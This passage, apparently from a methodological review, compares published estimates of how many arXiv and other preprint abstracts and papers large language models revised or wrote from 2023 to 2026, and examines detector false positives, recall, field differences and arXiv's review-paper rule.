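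Other studies, including He and Bu's analysis of 5.2 million journal papers, also report more use outside English-speaking countries. Differences in false positives are therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but the two-to-one ratio for 2025 is much less certain than the direction of the difference.

### Guessing native language from names

Affiliation is an imperfect guide to a researcher's native language. A study that sorts researchers by affiliation counts a Chinese postdoc at an American university as American, so the gap it finds between countries is probably smaller than the gap between native and non-native speakers.

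Cong and Zhu find that the share of LLM-revised abstracts rose faster among non-native speakers in 2023 and overtook the share among native speakers. Comparing ethnic groups, they estimate that LLMs revised nearly 25% of abstracts by East Asian researchers, about 18% by Muslim researchers and about 10% by Indian researchers. European and British researchers used LLMs least.

The arXiv data they describe contain names, affiliations and countries, but not native language or ethnicity. They probably inferred ethnicity from names, since their categories, such as "British", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "EastAsian", are typical of software that does this. Such software can't distinguish a Chen who grew up in Shanghai from one who grew up in San Francisco. It may also label a researcher from Jamaica or Nigeria with an English surname as British.

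Random mistakes in assigning authors to groups make the groups look more alike. Suppose LLMs revised 25% of one group's abstracts and 10% of another's, and the software assigned 15% of the authors in each group wrongly. The estimates would be about 23% and 12%, so the gap would shrink from 15 points to 10.5. Such mistakes can't create a difference where none exists, and the real gap between East Asian and European authors may be larger than the reported one.

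The bigger problem is that Cong and Zhu use ethnicity as a measure of native language. They describe African, East Asian, Indian and Muslim researchers as non-native English speakers and compare them with Western Europeans. But most Western Europeans aren't native English speakers either, and many Indian scientists did all their university studies in English. The low use of language models in Europe suggests that wealth, field, teaching and attitudes to AI also matter, along with language.

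Cong and Zhu's regression allows for field, seniority and gender, but false positives affect it. It covers 490,286 articles, and their data include only 250,632 from 2023, so nearly half of the articles must be from 2021 or 2022, when almost every flag was a false positive. Subtracting a baseline can correct a group's flagged share but not the label on a single abstract. At the seven-way classifiers' false positive rate of 7.75%, false positives probably make up more than half of the abstracts that the regression counts as revised.

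In the regression, British researchers have 60% higher odds of a "clarity" label than Western Europeans, while East Asian researchers have only 47% higher odds. Yet in the comparison over time, British researchers were among the least frequent users of language models. More than half of all false alarms get the clarity label, so the British odds are probably higher because British scientists write concise English without help.

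The "comprehensive" label produces few false alarms, so results based on it are more trustworthy. Compared with Western Europeans, East Asian researchers have about 2.3 times the odds of getting this label, and British researchers have about 15% lower odds. This supports a real difference in use, even after allowing for field and career stage.

### Junior and senior researchers

Cong and Zhu estimate that junior researchers were nearly three times as likely as senior ones to have an LLM revise their abstracts by the end of 2023. They call researchers senior if they had posted at least ten arXiv papers before 2021 or, by a second measure, had at least ten years of research experience by then. Both measures gave similar results.

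False positives probably don't explain this gap between junior and senior authors. Cong and Zhu found that GPT-3.5's comprehensive revisions resembled senior authors' writing on 8 of 11 measures, such as the number of words and the use of the present tense, so the classifier should, if anything, wrongly flag senior authors more often. Yet in the regression, each measure of seniority is associated with roughly half the odds of the comprehensive label. The association with the clarity label is much weaker, as it would be if false positives diluted it.

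Lower recall for senior researchers could account for some of the difference. Experienced writers may reject more of a chatbot's suggestions, and the classifier would then miss more of their revisions. To explain the whole gap, its recall for senior researchers would have to be about a third of that for junior ones.

A paper's authors usually include both junior and senior researchers. A doctoral student may write the abstract and have a chatbot revise it before a professor sees it, so an LLM-revised abstract is weak evidence of the professor's own habits. The order of authors can help identify the writer in fields where the first author does most of the writing. Liang and colleagues found higher estimates of LLM revision for first authors who post preprints more often. This doesn't contradict the result for seniority, since a doctoral student in machine learning may post several papers a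 year while a senior mathematician posts one.

### Abstracts in other languages

Little is known about accuracy on abstracts in languages other than English, because most of these studies use only English text. arXiv requires an English abstract even when the paper is in another language. Holzwarth and colleagues discarded all non-English papers. An English classifier's error rates don't apply to Chinese or Spanish text, and a list of English marker words is useless in those languages.

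The paired design should work in any language with enough older abstracts. Researchers would have an LLM revise them in the same language, train a new classifier and test it on held-out pairs. They would also need to measure the false positive rate in that language, since the rate for English abstracts would no longer apply.

Many English abstracts also start as drafts in another language. In the surveys that Holzwarth and colleagues collected, between 8% and 40% of researchers reported using LLMs for translation. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Cong and Zhu included translation in their training prompts, so nobody knows how well their classifiers detect it. Recall may well be high, since every English word in a translation comes from the LLM.

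Translation also complicates the comparison between native and non-native speakers. If an author who already used DeepL switches to ChatGPT, the estimated share of LLM-revised abstracts rises, even though a machine supplied the English wording both before and after the switch.

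## Estimated shares for arXiv and other preprint archives, 2023 to 2026

Published estimates of LLM use in preprints range from under 1% for mathematics to 87% for astronomy. The studies cover different years and count different things, from single sentences to whole papers that contain a machine-like passage. The table lists the main estimates, roughly by date. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) is the source of the rows comparing computer science review papers with other papers.

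| Study | Archive | Period | Text scored | Method | What counts as a case | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv | August 2023 | Abstract | Classifier trained on pairs | Probability above one half | 12.6% |
| Cong and Zhu | arXiv | December 2023 | Abstract | Classifiers trained on pairs | Flagged share minus the rate before ChatGPT | 13.8% |
| Geng and Trotta | arXiv, computer science | October 2023 to January 2024 | Abstract | Word frequencies | Equivalent share of abstracts revised with one prompt | 35% |
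| Askitas | IZA discussion papers | After March 2023 | Abstract | Word-based classifier | Average probability | 32% (13% for 2010–2020) |
| Liang and colleagues | arXiv, computer science | September 2024 | Abstract | Mixture estimate | Sentences that an LLM substantially modified | 22.5% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | arXiv, computer science | 2023–2025 | Title and abstract | Mixture estimate, corrected | Share of text in an LLM's style | Reviews 21.4%, others 14.0% |
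| Elazar and Antoniak | arXiv, computer science | 2025 | Title and abstract | Pangram | Any label except "unlikely AI" | Reviews 43.3%, others 23.3% |
| Saad and Ting | arXiv, astronomy | 2024; 2025; early 2026 | Main text | Marker-word counts | Markers as frequent as in papers that disclose LLM use | 20%; 54%; 87% |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham | arXiv, economics | Up to 2026 | Full text | Pangram | At least one 300-word window classified as AI | Almost 50% |
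| Goldsmith-Pinkham | NBER working papers | Up to 2026 | Full text | Pangram | At least one 300-word window classified as AI | About 25% |
| unslop | arXiv, ten fields | April to June 2026 | Main text | Own detector | Score that only 0.4% of older papers reach | About 32% |

### 2023

The two large classifier studies of 2023 agree fairly well. Bao and colleagues reported 12.6% for August, which falls to 10% or 11% after correction for their classifier's errors. Cong and Zhu estimated 13.8% for December. A rise of about three points in four months is plausible, since use grew from almost nothing that year.

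The agreement is partly coincidence, because the two studies cover different mixes of fields. Bao and colleagues used 233,997 preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv and a sample of 106,357 from arXiv. If their overall estimate weights every preprint equally, more than two thirds of the weight falls on biology and medicine. Cong and Zhu covered only arXiv, and estimated 11% for biology and 22% for computer science.

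Cong and Zhu's results also leave a couple of percentage points of uncertainty. Their estimates for the six kinds of revision add up to 15.8% for the last quarter of 2023, but the quarter's average should be below the 13.8% for December because use was still rising. The quarterly figures come from the seven-way classifiers, which produce more false alarms than the two-way ones.

Commercial detectors produced much lower estimates for the same year. Holzwarth and colleagues list one study that ran Originality.AI on the full text of computer science papers from arXiv and found a share of 7% in November 2023. Another study ran several detectors on natural language processing abstracts and got 7% with one and 4% with another. Holzwarth and colleagues left out a third detector because it flagged many papers from before 2022.

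Cong and Zhu's estimate of 22% for computer science is three times the Originality.AI figure, though it comes only a month later. Originality.AI's low recall on revised text, a problem GPTZero also had, probably explains most of the difference.

### 2024

Liang and colleagues estimated that large language models had revised 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts in September 2024, up from about 18% in February 2024. Cong and Zhu's estimate for December 2023 was already 22%, but the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because Liang and colleagues count sentences, which gives lower shares than counting abstracts.

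Subtracting the share the method found in November 2022 lowers the computer science estimate to about 20%. The subtraction makes more difference in mathematics, where it removes 2.5 percentage points and lowers the estimate from 7.7% to about 5%.

bioRxiv and SSRN have received less attention than arXiv. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the abstracts of 1.2 million preprints from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, dated January 2018 to June 2024. This is the largest collection in any of these studies, but they used the scores to identify authors who had started using LLMs, and their main text gives no overall share for any archive.

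Qi and colleagues also studied two million preprints in *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?* (2025). Holzwarth and colleagues cite it as evidence that LLMs have led to more submissions and faster reviewing, but do not include it in their table of prevalence estimates.

### arXiv's rule on review papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that it would no longer accept unpublished review, survey and position papers in computer science. It said that LLM-generated reviews had become common, but gave no figures. Elazar and Antoniak tested whether reviews contained more LLM text than other papers.

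They sampled 500 computer science papers a month from 2020 to 2025 and used Google's Gemma 2 to sort them into reviews and other papers by title and abstract. They applied a mixture estimate based on adjectives to the whole sample and ran Pangram on 100 papers a month from 2023 on. For 2023 to 2025 combined, the mixture estimate was 21.4% for reviews and 14.0% for other papers. Pangram's results were similar, at 20.0% and 11.4%.

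The mixture estimate needed a large correction because it found LLM text in 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of other papers from 2020 to 2022, while Pangram flagged none. Reviews probably used adjectives such as "comprehensive" more than other papers did even before LLMs. Elazar and Antoniak applied the Rogan–Gladen formula with a separate false positive rate for each group and assumed a recall of 100%. Without the correction, the estimates would have been about 32% for reviews and 16% for other papers, and false positives made up more than half of that gap.

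Errors in sorting the papers have the opposite effect. The test results for Gemma 2 imply that it labelled about 4 of 83 non-review papers as reviews. The usual error rate should be lower, because the test sample contained many hard cases. But only 8% of the papers from 2025 were labelled as reviews, so even a few such errors per hundred papers would mean that many of these were ordinary papers. This mixing makes the two groups look more alike, so the real gap is probably larger than the measured one.

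arXiv was right that reviews contain more LLM text, but it receives few of them. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that it received about 12,000 reviews and 142,000 other papers in computer science in 2025. Going by Pangram, 4,783 of the reviews and 26,801 of the other papers were LLM-generated, so reviews made up only 15% of the LLM-generated papers. They argue that banning reviews therefore makes little sense as a way to save moderators time. The ban also affects some topics much more than others, since almost half of the papers in Computers and Society count as reviews, compared with 2.4% in computer vision.

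Elazar and Antoniak could study only the papers that arXiv had posted, which leaves a gap in their argument. They asked for data on submissions but did not get any. arXiv's moderators may already have rejected many generated reviews, in which case such reviews took up more of the moderators' time than one would guess from the posted papers.

arXiv has since adopted a broader limit. After a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, it restricted each submitter to two new papers a month from October, citing thin, fragmented and machine-written papers.

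These rules change which papers later studies can sample. The first rule should have little effect on the overall share. If arXiv had posted no reviews in 2025, Pangram's estimated share for computer science would have fallen from about 25% to 23%.

### Two methods that cross in 2025

Elazar and Antoniak's yearly counts show how differently their two methods describe the growth of LLM use. The figures below combine reviews and other papers in computer science:

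| Method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture estimate | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| Pangram | 3% | 7% | 21% |

The last Pangram figure is uncertain. Elazar and Antoniak report that 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers were LLM-generated in 2025, which would give 25% overall, but their counts of LLM-generated papers imply 39.4% and 18.9%. The higher figures fit their three-year averages better.

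The methods agree in 2025 only because Pangram's share at least tripled that year. The mixture estimate rose mostly in 2024 and then almost stopped rising.

The two estimates probably differ because the methods detect different kinds of use. In 2023 and 2024, many authors had a chatbot polish a draft, which added adjectives typical of LLMs but left much of the text close enough to human writing that Pangram didn't flag it. Later, more authors probably had LLMs write whole passages, which Pangram detects well. By then, newer models had also stopped using some of the early marker words, which would lower the mixture estimate. Goldsmith-Pinkham likewise found that Pangram's share in economics "really takes off in 2025", and linked this to AI agents.

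### Economics and the ten-field sample

The estimate of almost half for arXiv economics papers depends on a broad definition. Goldsmith-Pinkham counts a paper if Pangram classifies any 300-word window in it as AI. A 12,000-word paper has 40 such windows, so one generated paragraph in the literature review could be enough for the paper to count.

Papers of that length have so many windows that if Pangram wrongly flagged one human-written window in a thousand, about 4% of the papers would contain a false alarm. It flagged almost no papers from 2022, so its error rate per window must be well below one in a thousand.

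The share was about half as high for working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), although the field, detector and definition were the same. NBER papers come mostly from established economists at American universities, while arXiv is open to a much wider group. An estimate for economics papers in one archive may therefore be far off for another.

unslop reports 47% for economics and finance papers on arXiv, almost the same figure as Goldsmith-Pinkham's. But its detector gives the whole body of a paper one score, and a single generated paragraph would seldom push that score over the threshold. The two figures would therefore match only by chance, or because most papers with any AI window contain many of them.

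The share of papers that unslop flagged across its ten groups of fields peaked at about 39% in early 2026 and was about 32% in the latest complete quarter. The fall could be partly noise. If the 39% is for a single month, it is based on about 250 papers and has a margin of error of six percentage points. The detector may also be worse at recognising text from newer models.

The 32% gives each group roughly equal weight, because unslop sampled about 25 papers a month from each, regardless of how many the group had. A figure for all of arXiv, weighted by group size, would probably be well above 32%. For example, the simple average for computer science (65%) and mathematics (0.7%) is 33%. Weighting by Elazar and Antoniak's paper counts for 2025 raises it to 47%, because computer science has more than twice as many papers as mathematics.

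### Astronomy and the assumed trend

Saad and Ting analysed the main text of 207,111 astronomy papers from 2015 to mid-2026. They counted 38 marker words in each paper relative to its length, so that length alone wouldn't make a paper look more machine-written.

Their estimate needs two reference rates. Papers from before 2020 show how often people use the words without an LLM, and 392 papers whose authors disclosed LLM use show how often the words appear in assisted text. The correction formula then gives the share, with word rates in place of flagged shares.

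By 2025 the markers were 2.6 times as common as before 2020. Saad and Ting's simplest calculation gives a share of 61%. This corresponds to the markers being about 3.6 times as common in assisted text as in human text, since (2.6 − 1) / (3.6 − 1) is about 61%.

The calculation assumes that people's own use of the words has not changed since 2020. Saad and Ting's full statistical model replaces this with three possible trends:

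- **Linear.** The rise in marker words before 2020 continued at the same pace. This gives the main estimate of 54% for 2025.
- **Tracked.** Human use of the markers changed as much as the use of neutral words such as "galaxy" and "observed". This gives a higher figure.
- **Frozen.** Human use stopped changing in 2020, so the model attributes all later change to LLMs. This gives the highest figure, about 80%.

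The choice of trend can therefore change the estimate by 26 points, while the statistical margin is only eight points either way. Saad and Ting prefer the linear trend because it is the most conservative and they see no reason why the earlier drift would have stopped.

The astronomy blogger telescoper objects that language was changing long before LLMs and that the analysis seems to attribute all change after 2022 to them. This is true of the frozen version, but the linear version allows for drift at the old pace and would be wrong only if human vocabulary had started to change faster. The blogger suggests comparing 2006–2010 with 2011–2015 as a control, which would be a good test because it would show how much apparent LLM use the method finds when there was none.

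As a weaker check on the years just before ChatGPT, Saad and Ting assumed no LLM use until late 2022 instead of 2020, which changed the 2025 estimate by four percentage points.

Two other choices affect the estimate about as much as the trend does. The estimate rises by 22 points if authors who disclose LLM use have twice as many marker words as those who don't disclose it, and falls by four points if they have half as many. Using a different list of 34 words, which Saad and Ting selected from astronomy papers, raises it by 13 points. LLM use was common in astronomy in 2025 even under the assumptions that gave the lowest estimate, 36%.

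The 87% estimate for early 2026 is less certain because assisted papers have become harder to tell from unassisted ones. Saad and Ting estimate that assisted papers used the marker words 3.5 times as often as unassisted papers in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. At the lower ratio, a small error in the assumed human rate changes the estimated share considerably. If people used the words 10% more often than assumed, and assisted papers still used them 1.5 times as often as people did, the estimate would fall from 87% to 61%. At the 2023 ratio, the same error would lower it only to 75%.

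The ratio of 1.5 also seems inconsistent with their estimate that the average rate over all astronomy papers in 2026 is about 2.5 times the background. The average can't be higher than the rate in assisted papers, so both figures can be right only if they use different backgrounds. The first may be relative to a rising trend and the second to the level before 2020.

### Differences between fields

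Four studies provide estimates for several arXiv fields. Those for Elazar and Antoniak below follow from their Pangram counts.

| Field | Cong and Zhu, December 2023 | Liang and colleagues, September 2024 | Elazar and Antoniak, 2025 | unslop, year to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 22% | 22.5% | 21% | 65% |
| Electrical engineering | 21% | 18.0% | – | 51% |
| Finance | 18% | – | – | 47%, with economics |
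| Statistics | 15% | – | 12% | 31% |
| Biology | 11% | – | – | 56% |
| Economics | 11% | – | – | 47%, with finance |
| Physics | 10% | – | 10% | 11% to 34%, by branch |
| Mathematics | 3.5% | 7.7% | 3% | 0.7% |

The table is mainly useful for comparing fields within a column. Computer science has the highest share in every column and mathematics the lowest, even though the four studies used quite different methods. Those differences make it misleading to compare figures along a row. The computer science share seems to stay flat for two years and then triple, whereas every study that applied one method over several years found growth.

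Biology and economics rank much higher in 2026 than they did in 2023, perhaps because they have caught up with the early adopters. Gray found a similar delay in journal articles, where engineering and computer science changed quickly in 2023 but psychology showed no significant change until 2024. Part of the shift could also be because Cong and Zhu scored abstracts, while unslop scored the body of the paper.

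Estimated shares vary widely between fields of physics. unslop flagged 34% of papers in applied physics, 24% in condensed matter, 14% in high-energy physics and 10.7% in astrophysics. Saad and Ting found smaller differences within astronomy, from 44% for instrumentation to 65% for cosmology.

### Why abstracts and full texts give different shares

Some studies found more LLM use in abstracts than in longer parts of the same papers, and one found the opposite:

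| Study | Papers | Abstract | Longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science, September 2024 | 22.5% | 19.6% (introduction) |
| Liang and colleagues | Mathematics, September 2024 | 7.7% | 4.1% (introduction) |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science, 2023–2025 | 12% | 7% or more (full text) |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy, 2025 | 75% | 54% (main text) |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers, December 2025 | 68% | 89% (main text) |

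Authors seem to use LLMs more for abstracts than for most other parts of a paper. In computer science, Liang and colleagues found higher shares in abstracts, introductions, related work and conclusions than in methods and experiments sections. They suggest that authors like to use LLMs for summarising.

The estimated share of whole papers revised by LLMs depends on how a study counts them. Suppose an LLM rewrote only the 200-word abstract of a 6,000-word paper. A study of abstracts would count the paper as revised. A detector that gives the whole paper one score would almost certainly not flag it, because the abstract makes up only about 3% of the words. A method that looks for signs of LLM use anywhere in the paper might still count it.

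If any trace of a language model is enough to count a text as revised, the estimated share is higher for longer texts. In the biomedical data, the estimate was 89% for whole papers but 40% for random 255-word passages from the same papers.

Longer papers can also create an apparent increase in LLM use. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words and similar units in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. If people use a word once in 10,000 words, it appears in 36% of papers of the 2015 length and 47% of papers of the 2025 length. Someone who checked only whether the word was present, and expected 36%, would conclude that LLMs had helped with at least 17% of the papers.

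Projecting the earlier trend should remove much of this error if papers lengthen at a steady pace. But Saad and Ting applied the presence-based method of Holzwarth and colleagues to full astronomy papers and got 47% for the marker words and 51% for neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which they attribute to papers getting longer.

The test is somewhat harsh. Nearly every astronomy paper contains at least one of the ten neutral words, so the estimate divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors. The result is still a good reason to prefer counts per word for full texts.

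Saad and Ting argue that estimates for abstracts and full texts agree once a study counts per word and calibrates each kind of text separately. Their estimates are 75% for abstracts, plus or minus 16 points, and 54% for main texts, plus or minus 8, so the ranges barely overlap. Elsewhere in the paper they give 61% for abstracts, which would fit their argument much better. The margin for abstracts is so wide because abstracts provide about a thirtieth of the text.

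Elazar and Antoniak found that Pangram flagged full texts about half as often as abstracts, but they checked full texts only for the 430 papers whose abstracts it had already flagged. It flagged 249 of those texts. This design could not have found a higher share for full texts than for abstracts, because it left out papers with a human abstract and a machine-written body. Such papers may well exist, since unslop found one whose abstract scored far lower than its body. The true share for full texts in their sample is therefore at least 7%, and could be higher than the share for abstracts.

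### Which differences remain

Adjusting for dates removes some apparent disagreements. The 14.0% for computer science papers other than reviews is an average over three years, during which the mixture estimate rose from 6.2% in 2023 to 17.0% in 2024 and 18.9% in 2025. Liang and colleagues' 22.5% is for September 2024 and falls to about 20% after subtracting the level before ChatGPT. The estimates for 2024 then differ by about three points instead of eight, and part of the remaining difference is growth during the year.

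Different definitions explain much of the gap between the early 2024 estimates of 18% and 35% for computer science. They also help explain why Pangram flagged only about 3% of computer science abstracts in 2023, while classifiers trained on revised abstracts found 22% by December. Most early use was probably revision, which Pangram's makers had not yet trained it to recognise.

A strict threshold has a similar effect. Of the four detectors Jabarian and Imas tested, only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Studies that use such a low rate miss lightly revised papers, so their estimates are closer to the share of heavily assisted papers. Correcting unslop's 32% for its stated recall of 85% raises it to 37%, but that recall is for text an LLM wrote and is surely lower for lightly revised papers.

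The estimates for computer science still differ. Pangram's is about 21% or 25% of abstracts in 2025, and unslop's is 65% of main texts in the year to July 2026. The midpoints of the two periods are seven months apart. If Pangram's share had kept growing as fast as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would have reached 40% to 55% in that time. The rest of the gap could come from scoring abstracts rather than main texts, or from differences between the detectors. Nobody has run both detectors on the same papers.

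The largest unexplained difference between estimates is in astronomy. unslop flagged 10.7% of astrophysics papers from the year to July 2026, while Saad and Ting estimate 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026. Both used main texts from arXiv, and the periods overlap, so differences in date or text length can't explain much of the gap.

If about 70% of astronomy papers contained some LLM wording, unslop's detector flagged only one in seven of them. One possible explanation is that astronomers use LLMs about as widely as computer scientists but much more lightly. Nearly all who disclose LLM use mention only grammar, clarity or editing. But the detector may also be poor at recognising machine-written astronomy, or Saad and Ting's assumed human trend may be too low. Running the detector on the 392 papers that disclose LLM use would help to distinguish between these explanations. If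 it flagged only about a seventh of them, light use would be enough to explain the low detection rate. If it flagged most of them, Saad and Ting's estimate would probably be too high.
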